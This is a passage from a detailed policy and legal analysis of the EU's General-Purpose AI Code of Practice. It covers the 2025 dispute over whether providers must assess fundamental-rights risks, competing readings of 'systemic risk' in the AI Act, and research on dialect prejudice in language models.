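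### What the industry asked for

The large trade associations said little about the list in their public criticism. Kroet quotes two of them in the Euronews article *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*. CCIA, a technology lobby group, objected to the copyright and transparency duties and to "burdensome external risk assessments". DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, thought the draft somewhat better than the last one but complained that the Act itself does not require third-party assessments. Neither is quoted as asking for fewer named risks. A shorter list would still have eased their main complaint by giving outside assessors less to examine.

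More generally, they argued that the Code must not go beyond the Act. The Disruptive Competition Project, CCIA's policy blog, said the Code should be judged only against the Act, not by comparing drafts. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic (2025) also asked for a Code fully aligned with the Act. Alignment with the Act favours a short list only if the chairs' reading of Article 3(65) is correct. On a broader reading, a Code that let providers leave out rights risks would fall short of the Act.

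Some wanted the list cut further. ACM Europe TPC, the European policy committee of a professional society for computing, had asked the chairs to remove automated AI research from the first draft's list. Hugging Face proposed keeping only cyber offence as a compulsory risk. The other three would move to Appendix 1.2, at least until the first review in two years, and large developers worried about those risks could continue their research.

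In arguing for a short list, Hugging Face cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from the language models of the time. It also saw no convincing evidence that better models played a major part in online misinformation, and considered loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. These judgements concerned the models of early 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Its argument about competition has held up better. It argued that large companies can always produce tests that look relevant to a vaguely defined risk, while small and open developers depend on methods that the scientific community has agreed on. It also doubted that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, because small teams were increasingly building models that matched the best.

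Hugging Face did not propose discrimination or privacy as replacements for the three risks it wanted to move. It thought clear commitments on transparency and copyright would do more good, and regretted that the draft no longer required providers to tell downstream companies what their training data contained.

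## The case for mandatory assessment of rights risks, and the protests of spring 2025

Hugging Face wanted providers to have to assess fewer risks, but most other critics of the risk list wanted them to have to assess more. Within three weeks of the third draft's publication on 11 March 2025, human rights groups, a few AI safety organisations and eight people who had negotiated the AI Act publicly asked for the assessment of rights risks to become compulsory. Writers, journalists and publishers also attacked the draft in those weeks, mostly over copyright.

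### Why the critics wanted compulsory assessment

The European arm of CDT was among the first to object. Kroet reported the day after the draft's publication that its programme director, Laura Lazaro Cabrera, had told Euronews that the draft "confirms what many of us had feared". Much of CDT's full analysis, published on 18 March, is about the law. CDT thinks the chairs read the definition of systemic risk too narrowly and relied on other EU laws that would not fill the gap. The critics also had practical reasons for wanting the model's provider to assess these risks.

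Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on data and AI, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for an engine, so they don't have to start again with every vehicle that contains it. Similarly, if a provider finds and corrects a bias in its model, thousands of downstream companies may not have to. The comparison is imperfect because an engine does much the same job in every car, while a model's uses vary. A bias against a dialect matters a great deal in recruitment but very little in a program that summarises weather data. Testing the model therefore cannot replace testing the finished product, but it can catch problems that many products would share.

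Providers are also often the only ones who can search and clean their training data, because most keep it private. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a dataset of images and captions that developers used to train some popular models. Outside researchers were able to find child sexual abuse material in it only because the dataset was open.

This is probably the critics' best practical argument, although the draft partly addressed the problem. As CDT acknowledges, it would have required providers to document how they detected identifiable biases and unsuitable data, including abuse material. It would not have required them to share that documentation with downstream companies or to minimise the personal data they used.

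CDT also found the draft hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act, which already makes providers report rights violations as serious incidents. Article 41 lets the Commission write its own rules if a technical standard, including one for general-purpose models, neglects those rights. CDT found it "perplexing" that neglecting rights could be a reason to reject a standard but not a code. Article 41 is good evidence that the legislators cared about rights in the rules for models, though it doesn't settle which risks meet the definition in Article 3(65).

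WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, was more concerned about who decides which systemic risks to assess. In its comments of 28 March, it wrote that providers "should not be the sole decision-makers". It also worried that a provider could select a rights risk and still test for it badly. The draft's evaluation methods were mainly technical, and providers had to consult affected people only "where possible and relevant". WITNESS wanted studies of how people actually use a model to be an integral part of the assessment.

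WITNESS still called the draft "a step forward" and asked for changes, including third-party assessment of all general-purpose models by default. That requirement would have covered many models outside the Act's strictest class.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a member of three of the four working groups, was blunter. It called optional assessment of rights risks "UNACCEPTABLE" and contrary to Article 56(4), which says that codes should take account of the interests of affected people. It proposed replacing "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to". This would have strengthened the transparency section, which merely encouraged signatories to consider publishing their documentation, but it would have done little about rights risks, because the condition about high-impact capabilities would still have let providers leave them out.

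### The negotiators' letter

The most prominent protest came from people who had negotiated the law. Eight of them wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy. Their letter became public on 25 March, and Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that they sent it at the end of the previous week.

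Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, had led the European Parliament's work on the Act as a rapporteur. Six of the others had been shadow rapporteurs, who follow a law on behalf of their political groups: Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune from the centre-right, Petar Vitanov from the social democrats, Svenja Hahn from the liberals, and Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky from the Greens. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had led the negotiations for the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. Clune and Vitanov had already left the Parliament, although Agence Europe counts seven of the eight as members.

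They wrote that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was now "suddenly entirely voluntary", and that Parliament and Council had never intended this in their agreement. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) quotes them as calling it "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty for the chairs to reinterpret and narrow an agreed law through a code. Their legal argument was that the chairs had confused the test for putting a model in the strictest class with the test for which risks its provider must then assess.

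According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), the letter's signatories also warned that providers of the most influential models might adopt more extreme political positions, make election manipulation easier, contribute to discrimination or restrict freedom of information. They asked Virkkunen to make sure the Code protected society against such risks and, "if necessary", to reject a version that did not.

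Some of these dangers would come from a provider's own decisions. A company that deliberately gave its model a political slant would not reliably judge the resulting risk, even if the Code named that risk. In that case, outside assessment would help more than a longer list of risks that providers must assess.

"Suddenly entirely voluntary" was an exaggeration. The draft made assessing rights risks conditional, and only discrimination had lost its own entry on the compulsory list. But the worry was reasonable, because each provider would have judged for itself whether the condition applied.

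The signatories' account of what they intended deserves some weight, especially because they came from four political groups that often disagree about regulation. It is better evidence of Parliament's intentions than of the Council's, since only Artigas had negotiated for the member states. None of the eight spoke officially for either institution.

### The joint letter and its signatories

A second letter to Virkkunen appeared on 31 March (MLex, *EU's AI code doesn't protect fundamental rights, children, NGOs say*, 2025), one day after the deadline for written comments on the draft. In the version published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 16 organisations and individuals asked the Commission to put fundamental rights risks, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on the main list of risks.

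Several signatories work on particular rights. The 5Rights Foundation campaigns for children's rights online, ARTICLE 19 defends freedom of expression, and the European Writers' Council represents authors. Other signatories included CDT's European arm, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the campaign group Avaaz, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, and some academics, among them David Evan Harris, one of Lazaro Cabrera's co-authors.

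The two AI safety organisations, The Future Society and Pour Demain, signed the same letter. The signatories did not ask the chairs to drop any of the four named risks. They argued that if the Code named loss of control but left out other risks, providers might underestimate those. For these signatories, at least, protecting rights and preventing catastrophes were not competing aims, though two organisations cannot speak for everyone who works on AI safety.

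The letter's complaint of a "downgrading" of all three groups of risks is only partly accurate. Child sexual abuse material and intimate images had never been on the compulsory list, and the third draft weakened their position only by making risk tiers optional for them.

### Six predicted consequences

The signatories predicted six consequences if the Code treated these risks as mere "potential considerations". The third draft, published by the European Commission, supports some of these predictions better than others.

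The signatories feared that providers would stop investigating what risks a model posed and instead pick risks from a list, if they wished. Commitment II.3 of the draft was headed "Systemic risk identification", but it would have committed providers that signed the code to "selecting and further characterising" risks that were significant enough to need more work. Those providers would still have had to look beyond the four named risks, and a recital said they would consider current adoption rates and research trends when identifying risks. A conscientious provider would therefore have done some investigating, though the signatories were right that a less conscientious one could have stopped early.

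**Responsibility would move downstream.** This prediction is more convincing as a description of what would happen in practice than of the draft's terms. The draft did not transfer the model provider's duties to the companies that build on its model, and under a recital providers were to consider, as far as they could foresee, the systems that might contain their model. But if a provider decided not to assess bias in how its model handles job applications, a recruitment firm using the model would be the next company in a position to notice it. The firm would know much less about the model, and other rules would determine whether it had any duty to look for bias.

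Before a model's release, outside assessors would see only the risks its provider had picked, as CDT had also pointed out. It is less clear that this limit applied once the model was on the market, because Commitment II.11 also required providers to "facilitate exploratory independent external assessments" at that stage. An assessor might well have found a problem that the provider had missed, but by then people would already have been using the model. WITNESS adds that the exceptions could have let some companies avoid the pre-release assessment entirely.

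The signatories expected providers to argue that they could withhold information from downstream companies about risks they had not selected. The draft's wording gives this argument little support. Measure I.1.2 would have required providers to share any further information that downstream companies needed to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the AI Act. This duty had confidentiality safeguards but did not depend on which risks the provider had selected, so a recruitment firm, for example, could have used it to ask about bias.

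But CDT doubted that providers would share much with the firm under such a general clause, and a provider that had never tested for bias would have had no results to share. The public would also have learned less. The second draft had encouraged companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports with sensitive parts removed, while the third required them to publish information only where this was necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risks.

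**The Code would be a poor model for future standards.** The draft's preamble described the Code as a possible "bridge" to a harmonised standard. The signatories feared that a standard based on it would mention fundamental rights only for information, without telling companies to start looking for risks there. The worry is reasonable, since people who write standards often begin with an existing text, but it overlooks the duty to consult the second list. The draft's wording cannot show whether the signatories were right, because nobody had yet written the standard. The Commission could also have used its power under Article 41 to deal with a standard that neglected rights.

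The signatories argued that the Code would depart from international consensus. They cited the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs. The *International AI Safety Report* describes several harms from general-purpose AI as "already well established", including abuse material, biased outputs and privacy violations. This shows that the experts considered the harms real, but not that they agreed every developer should have to test for them before releasing a model.

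A more relevant example from Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues is the code of conduct that the G7 countries adopted for advanced AI in their Hiroshima process. Companies that follow it commit to paying attention to harmful bias, discrimination, privacy and threats to democratic values. The authors, one of whom worked on the Act in Parliament, write that legislators took recital 110 almost entirely from the G7 code. Since Article 56 requires the EU Code to take account of international approaches, the G7 code was a good reason to give rights more prominence.

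But the chairs were also following an international approach. One measure in their draft refers to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and which concentrate on severe risks. So there was more than one international approach to choose from, and the chairs had relied more on the one closest to the companies' existing practice.

### Who left the drafting

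The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) is the only organisation publicly known to have left the drafting in spring 2025. It announced its departure on 2 April. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* quotes its reasons as "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process". RSF was particularly worried about deepfakes and large-scale disinformation.

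RSF's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the Code did not contain "a single concrete provision" against the dangers that AI poses to reliable information. De La Feld also quotes him as saying, in French, that RSF would not play the useful idiot. The first reason is closely tied to the dispute about the list, because freedom of expression, democratic processes and false content were all on the second list. Providers had to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but its definition would not have covered a chatbot that simply gets the news wrong.

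RSF's complaint about influence is harder to assess. The chairs had held workshops for model providers in earlier rounds, and when the European Commission published the third draft, it announced that the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society. Companies therefore had direct access to the drafters that other participants had largely lacked. But the drafters needed the companies' technical knowledge, so access alone does not prove that the companies dictated the result.

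Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, took up the same complaint. At the end of April, they concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Kroet also reports that the United States' mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the Code. In June, the groups filed a complaint with the European Ombudsman, accusing the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting of conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

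Other participants may also have left. The French Senate's *Political opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), which its European affairs committee adopted on 14 May, refers to "some players leaving the negotiations". The committee named nobody, so it may have known of other departures or used the plural loosely to mean only RSF.

There is even less evidence of threats to leave, and no organisation is publicly known to have threatened to withdraw and then stayed. An organisation could easily have made such a threat in private, since many stakeholders were involved and some meetings barred participants from naming speakers. But there is no good basis for describing the protests as a wave of walkouts.

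Urging the Commission to reject the draft was much more common than leaving the process. On 28 March, a coalition of rights-holders that included film producers, publishers, record companies and the International Federation of Journalists declared that "no code would be better" than the third draft. Their grievance was copyright, as Meyer (2025) makes clear in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*. They objected, for example, that the draft required providers to respect only one method of keeping web crawlers away from protected work.

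A week earlier, organisations of journalists, literary translators and writers had called the Code's direction "toxic" and "industry-friendly" in a letter to Virkkunen and the AI Board, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Not fit for purpose* (2025). The European Writers' Council signed both that letter and the joint letter on fundamental rights, but most of the copyright coalition's criticism did not depend on which risks the chairs had listed.

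The negotiators wanted Virkkunen to reject the Code only if it failed to protect against risks to rights and democracy. The French senators wrote that assessing such risks "is not optional" and asked the Commission not to endorse a code that fell short of the Act. The joint letter, CAIDP and WITNESS mainly sought changes to the text. That was reasonable, because rejecting the Code would not by itself have produced a compulsory list of rights risks. Providers would still have had duties under Article 55, but no agreed explanation of them until the Commission wrote its own rules.

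### How the Commission and the chairs responded

Meyer reports that the Commission first replied in the last week of March, saying that the Code was a compromise and that it would look at the final draft before deciding whether to approve it. It gave this answer to both the negotiators' warning about systemic risks and the rights-holders' complaint about copyright. The reply left the Commission free to demand changes but did not address whether the negotiators were right about the law.

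The chairs had discussed the draft with civil society on 24 March, at a workshop where participants had agreed not to identify speakers. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues write that someone there spoke of the need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation, and they imply that the speaker was one of the drafters. If so, this explanation was more political than the one in the chairs' published notes, which relied on the Act's definition and on other laws. But one anonymous remark, retold by critics of the draft, cannot show why the chairs as a group changed the list.

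On 28 March the working group chairs met to review progress on the next version, according to Agence Europe's *Rights holders and authors’ collectives concerned about direction*. There is no public record of a point-by-point reply to either letter from the chairs or Virkkunen.

Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* reports that the Commission delayed the final Code from May until early summer amid public criticism and intense lobbying by large technology companies. The delay gave the chairs a chance to respond to the rights groups, but it also gave the companies more time to press for changes.

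On 25 June, the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and more than 40 other academics and civil society organisations wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, they warned that major providers had become less transparent and were testing new models less rigorously. They asked for mandatory third-party testing and, as the chairs later did, for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

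CAIDP, whose board includes Russell, repeated its own objection about optional rights assessments when it reported on the letter.

On 2 and 3 July, the Commission presented the final text at workshops that CAIDP described as a last attempt to persuade companies to sign. By then, several European industries were calling for a pause in applying the AI Act. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission refused to move the Act's legal deadlines but was willing to discuss when the Code would take effect, and suggested the end of 2025.

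The chairs gave their substantive answer in the final Code of 10 July, which revised the treatment of rights risks but kept their reading of the Act's definition. The AI Office and the AI Board published their favourable assessment of the Code on 1 August.

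## Whether the law limits systemic risks to those created by advanced capabilities

The chairs and the negotiators disagreed about which risks a provider must assess once its model is in the AI Act's strictest class. The chairs adopted a narrow reading, under which the provider must assess a risk only if that risk is itself "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The negotiators defended a broad reading, under which capability and reach determine which models the rules cover, and the provider of a covered model must assess every kind of risk that Article 3(65) mentions, including risks to fundamental rights.

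Under the broad reading, the provider of the model that ranked job applicants lower for writing in dialect would have to assess it for discrimination. Under the narrow reading, the provider could first question whether the bias was connected to the model's advanced capabilities.

### The text behind the narrow reading

Article 3(65) begins its definition of systemic risk by referring to high-impact capabilities. If capabilities mattered only for classifying models, that reference would be redundant, because Article 51 already makes high-impact capabilities the ordinary test for placing a model in the strictest class. Courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect. Recital 111 also gives the narrow reading some support, since it explains the classification rules on the basis that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

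Many critics have not answered this argument directly. The negotiators quoted the list of protected interests in Article 3(65) but not its opening words. MediaLaws also omits those words from its summary of the definition, then concludes that the second draft's two lists of risks appear to conflict with it. The joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology does mention the chairs' reading and calls it "flawed", mainly because of recitals 110 and 111 and Article 51.

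CDT objects that the chairs required a causal link between advanced capabilities and each risk. It argues that the scale of a model's impact should count too, because a model that many companies build on will amplify existing risks.

Another possible reply is that the definition is too loosely drafted to be read so closely, but that is a weak reason to ignore a condition altogether. Legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis finds the definition's language ambiguous and partly redundant, with "high-impact" and "significant impact" in the same sentence, according to Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. If the legislators repeated themselves there, they may also have done so in the opening words.

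### The text behind the broad reading

Supporters of the broad reading point out that, under the definition, the models' reach alone can make a risk's impact on the Union market significant. This suggests that the legislators saw wide use as a source of systemic risk in its own right. But reach only helps to show that the impact is significant, and a risk with wide reach must still meet the separate condition about capabilities.

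The recitals help the critics more but don't settle the dispute. Recital 110's examples include discriminatory content and harm to democratic processes, so the legislators clearly expected some risks of this kind to qualify. But they wrote that models "could pose" such risks, not that every model in the strictest class does. Recital 111 supports both sides. It refers to high capabilities, then immediately adds that a model can also belong in the class because of its "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

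CDT also cites recital 111, under which the thresholds for classifying models should be "strong predictors" of the associated systemic risk. It argues that a second test is unnecessary if a threshold already predicts systemic risk. But a threshold can indicate that a model probably poses some systemic risk without showing which risk.

Article 51 and Annex XIII are harder to reconcile with the narrow reading, because they allow the Commission to designate a model for its reach. Suppose the Commission designates a cheap, mid-range model because 50,000 European businesses use it. If systemic risks can come only from high-impact capabilities, and this model has none, its provider would have to assess systemic risks even though the model could not create any. The words "or an impact" in Article 51 would then have almost no effect, which is the same objection that supporters of the narrow reading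 make to the broad one.

The same problem appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission accepts that a provider can contest its model's classification by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. But the Commission adds that it could still designate the same model later under Annex XIII. A model that presents no systemic risk by the Commission's own reasoning could therefore become a "model with systemic risk". This is good evidence that the narrow reading does not fit the whole Act. It supports the broad reading less strongly for models that do have high-impact capabilities, since their providers would have systemic risks to assess under either reading.

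CDT also cites the duty to report serious incidents, which covers infringements of rights whether or not advanced capabilities caused them. But this duty could equally support the chairs' position, because the legislators could evidently write a duty about rights without mentioning capabilities, and they did not do so in Article 3(65).

### The comparison with the Digital Services Act

The negotiators compared the AI Act with the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under the DSA, every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess all four groups of systemic risks, including negative effects on fundamental rights.

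*Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) gives this comparison some support. The interests the two laws protect largely overlap, and Palumbo thinks their concepts of systemic risk may differ very little in practice. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, when a very large platform contains an AI model, compliance with the DSA's risk rules normally counts as compliance with the corresponding rules of the AI Act, unless significant new risks emerge. This presumption suggests that the risks covered by the two laws overlap at least partly.

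However, the DSA has no general definition of systemic risk and no condition about advanced capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, add that it doesn't require an effect on the Union market either, although both laws rest on the same treaty article. They prefer the DSA's approach, but the contrast poses a difficulty for the negotiators, because the legislators could have copied the DSA's structure and chose different wording.

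The negotiators used the comparison only to argue that once a model is in the strictest class, its risks need no further test of "severity or significance". They did not explain why the test of specificity should also be dropped.

### How much the negotiators' account counts

The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets a law mainly from its wording, context and purpose. It can also use documents from the legislative process, but the negotiators wrote their letter nine months after that process ended with the Act's adoption. In *Antonissen* (1991), the Court refused to rely on a declaration that the Council had recorded in its minutes when adopting a law, because the law's text did not refer to it. The Court would probably give the negotiators' letter even less weight. A negotiating draft that showed why the legislators wrote "specific to" would be much better evidence.

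The negotiators' second legal argument was that the chairs had no power to make this choice. They cited Case C-355/10, in which the European Parliament challenged a Council decision on the surveillance of the EU's sea borders. The Council had adopted the decision to supplement the Schengen Borders Code, but it allowed border guards to stop and search ships and to take the people on board to another country. The Court annulled it in 2012 because such rules involved political choices and affected fundamental rights, so only the legislature could adopt them. The negotiators quoted the Court's explanation that the essential rules on a subject belong in the basic legislation and that the legislature may not delegate them.

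Which risks the providers of the most powerful models must examine is plausibly an essential choice. But the border decision had legal force, while the rules in codes of practice, as Torchio and Goodger point out, are not legally binding. If the chairs read the Act too narrowly, every provider still has the wider duty under Article 55.

The argument is also partly circular, because the Code takes a choice away from the legislature only if it departs from the Act, and whether it does is the question in dispute. The same principle could also count against the critics. If the narrow reading is correct, a binding code that made every provider assess discrimination would have added a duty the legislature never adopted.

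C-355/10 would be more relevant if the Code acquired legal force. MediaLaws notes that the Commission can approve a code through an implementing act, which under Article 56 would give it general validity within the Union. Parliament could then challenge the act in court, much as it challenged the border decision. Without such an act, the Code still shapes how the Commission enforces the law, which is a fair reason to worry about a mistaken reading in it, but the Court considered a different situation in 2012.

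### Three meanings of "specific"

Even if every risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, the result depends on what "specific" means. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three possibilities:

- a strict meaning, on which only the most advanced models create that kind of risk;
- a comparative meaning, on which weaker models may create it too, but the most advanced models make it significantly worse; and
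- a loose meaning, on which it is enough that the risk comes from something the most advanced models can do, such as producing text, even if weaker models can do the same.

In the table below, the entries for CBRN risks, discrimination and false information largely follow their analysis. The other entries apply the same tests to more of the disputed risks.

| Risk | Strict meaning | Comparative meaning | Loose meaning |
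|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Discrimination | Fails | Arguably passes | Passes |
| False information that a model invents | Fails | Doubtful | Passes |
| Election manipulation | Fails | Passes if better models are more persuasive | Passes |
| Leaks of personal data | Fails | Depends on the evidence | Passes |
| Non-consensual intimate images | Fails | Depends on the evidence | Passes |

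The strict meaning would exclude CBRN risks along with discrimination, because older models can also give some help to a person who wants to build a weapon. The chairs cannot have intended that, since they made CBRN risks compulsory. In a longer early draft of their paper, Hacker and colleagues infer from the Code's treatment of CBRN risks that specificity can be a matter of degree. To dismiss discrimination, a provider would therefore have to show that older models are about as harmful, not just that they are biased too.

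The loose meaning is too broad. Article 3(64) seems to require only that a model match a capability of the most advanced models, and one could argue that a model does this just by generating ordinary text. But then almost any general-purpose model would have high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 would no longer separate the most strictly regulated models from the rest. Hacker and colleagues would welcome a more open definition, but they reject this reading because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computation. The Commission's guidelines also rely on benchmarks, since a provider that denies its model has such capabilities should send the Commission actual or forecast benchmark results.

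Hacker and colleagues conclude that the remaining meaning, the comparative one, prevails. It fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and the statement in recital 110 that systemic risks "increase" with capabilities. But they dislike one consequence of this reading, which is that a very serious harm is not a systemic risk if it is no worse in the best models than in older ones.

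### What has to get worse

The comparative meaning raises a further difficulty for discrimination, because a risk can grow through a higher error rate or through wider use. Suppose an older model and a newer one each wrongly rank 5 in every 100 applicants lower because they write in dialect. Employers use the older model for 100,000 such applicants a year and the newer one for 2 million. The error rate is the same, but the number of people harmed each year rises from 5,000 to 100,000.

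This risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities if the legal test is how the two models behave, but it may be if the test is the total harm and employers use the newer model more because of what it can do. Hacker and colleagues accept this kind of argument. They conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk because the most advanced models are more widely used and trusted, even though research on whether bias grows with model size is mixed.

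This conclusion is reasonable where employers choose a model because it is better at the job, but less convincing where a model has many users because it is free or comes with their office software. Recital 110 mentions capabilities and reach separately, which suggests that the legislators regarded them as different things. A provider could therefore accept the comparative meaning and still argue that its model's popularity is irrelevant.

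False information is a harder case, because more advanced models usually make fewer mistakes. In an early draft, Hacker and colleagues thought the definition did not cover invented information. In the later version they see "a narrow road" to including it, since people may be more likely to believe and act on a falsehood that a better model presents convincingly. They are more confident about including environmental damage because, they argue, the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. This is a strained reading of the text, however, because the electricity a model consumes is something its capabilities require, and not obviously a risk specific to them.

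The comparison also needs a baseline, and the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as models improve. Hacker and colleagues argued in their draft for a more stable standard, perhaps the best models of August 2024, when the Act entered into force. Otherwise a model could leave the strictest class because competitors had released better ones, even if just as many employers used it and it was just as biased. The Commission could try to bring it back by designating it for its reach, but would then face the gap in the narrow reading under Annex XIII.

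A risk to fundamental rights must also have a significant impact on the Union market. This is probably not a serious obstacle for discrimination. Hacker and colleagues note that biased hiring keeps qualified people out of suitable jobs and that biased credit scoring restricts access to capital. The condition could matter more for damage to someone's reputation or to public debate, which has no obvious price. Hacker and colleagues would solve this by treating fundamental rights as part of the legal framework that makes up the Union market, but would prefer legislators to delete the condition. Palumbo doubts that the reference to the market matters much in practice, because large risks to society also affect the market indirectly.

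### What the Commission and legal scholars have concluded

The Commission has used language that suits both sides. Its July 2025 guidelines describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models", which is close to the chairs' position. The accompanying notice, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025), states that systemic risks "include risks to fundamental rights and safety" and describes the models in the strictest class as the "most advanced or most impactful".

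The European Commission's questions and answers are closer to the broad reading. In a version from March 2025 or earlier, it described systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". In a later FAQ, it treats the computation threshold as a sign that a model could affect the Union market through its reach or through harm to interests including fundamental rights.

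These statements are compatible if "specific" has its comparative meaning, because a risk to rights can then be systemic when advanced models make it worse. But they leave open how much worse it must be and whether wider use counts. The guidelines are mainly about which models the rules cover, and the Commission leaves particular measures to codes of practice. In July 2025 the chairs were still asking the Commission to confirm their reading, so they evidently did not consider the matter settled.

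Hacker and colleagues have examined the word "specific" more closely than other legal scholars. Although they sympathize with the critics, in their early draft they called it a "valid argument" that conventional bias can occur in much simpler systems, and thought the problem "difficult to fix without amending the Act". They propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the criteria for covered models, which is roughly what the negotiators say the Act already does.

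Palumbo is more favourable to the broad reading, but compares the interests that the two laws protect and says little about specificity. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible and uncertain legal category rather than resolving uncertainty about these models. Karathanasis asks whether providers will exploit this uncertainty, for example by accepting that a risk is significant while denying that it is "systemic".

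The chairs were probably right that each risk has to meet the condition about capabilities, at least for models with high-impact capabilities, but rights risks could still meet it. The chairs assumed that the four named risks met the condition for every model in the strictest class, and left each provider to decide whether discrimination did. The Act's wording alone does not justify this difference in treatment. Justifying it would require evidence that advanced capabilities make the four risks significantly worse but do not do the same for discrimination.

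### Who could settle the point

The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The question could reach the EU courts if the Commission fined a provider for failing to assess discrimination and the provider appealed. If the Commission designated a model as posing systemic risk because of its reach, the provider could also argue that the designation made no sense without advanced capabilities. A national court could also refer the question to the Court of Justice if a case before it depended on the definition of systemic risk.

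All of this is more likely if the Commission takes the broad view, or a generous version of the comparative view. Providers have no reason to sue if the Commission lets them leave out rights risks. Campaign groups would struggle to bring a case, because private parties usually have to show that an EU measure concerns them directly and individually. The chairs' reading could therefore guide enforcement for years without any judge examining it.

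Parliament and the Council could act sooner by amending the AI Act, as they have already done once through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. They could adopt the broad reading by removing the words about high-impact capabilities from Article 3(65), or confirm the comparative reading by stating that a risk qualifies if advanced capabilities or wide use significantly increase it. Unless they do, or a case reaches the Court, the AI Office will decide the matter in practice each time it receives a provider's report and chooses whether to question the omission of a risk.

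## Whether rights harms arise in the model and grow with capability

Discrimination can begin in a model, in a product that contains it, or in the way an employer uses that product. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) traces bias to every stage from data collection to user feedback. For example, a model may learn past employers' preferences from its training data, or an English-only model may misunderstand people when a company uses it in a multilingual setting. A provider can look for learned preferences before release, but it may not foresee the language problem until a customer has chosen the setting.

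Whether a rights harm belongs to the model or only to the application therefore depends on the harm, on whether a provider can measure it before release, and on whether it gets worse as models improve. This last factor also matters legally if a risk counts as "specific" to advanced capabilities when those capabilities make it significantly worse.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Critics of the third draft relied on *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 12 models short texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. In one set, they paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with Standard American English translations, so that only the dialect differed. They then compared how likely each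 model was to describe writers of each dialect with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded among people since 1933. When the team asked about African Americans by name, the answers were much more positive. GPT-4's top five words included "intelligent" and "brilliant" for African Americans, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" for writers of the dialect.

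The team also tested hypothetical decisions, in which the models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in the standard dialect. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively.

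Larger models handled the dialect better and showed less open prejudice, but their hidden prejudice was stronger. Training with human feedback, in which a developer adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer, improved GPT-3.5's statements about African Americans when the group was named, but had no clear effect on the prejudice against the dialect.

This is good evidence that discrimination can arise in the model, because the researchers found it without using any recruitment or court software. It is weaker evidence about the trend today, because the newest model was a 2023 version of GPT-4 and most of the others were much smaller and older. The conviction test was also unrealistic, since no court would convict someone based on a single tweet.

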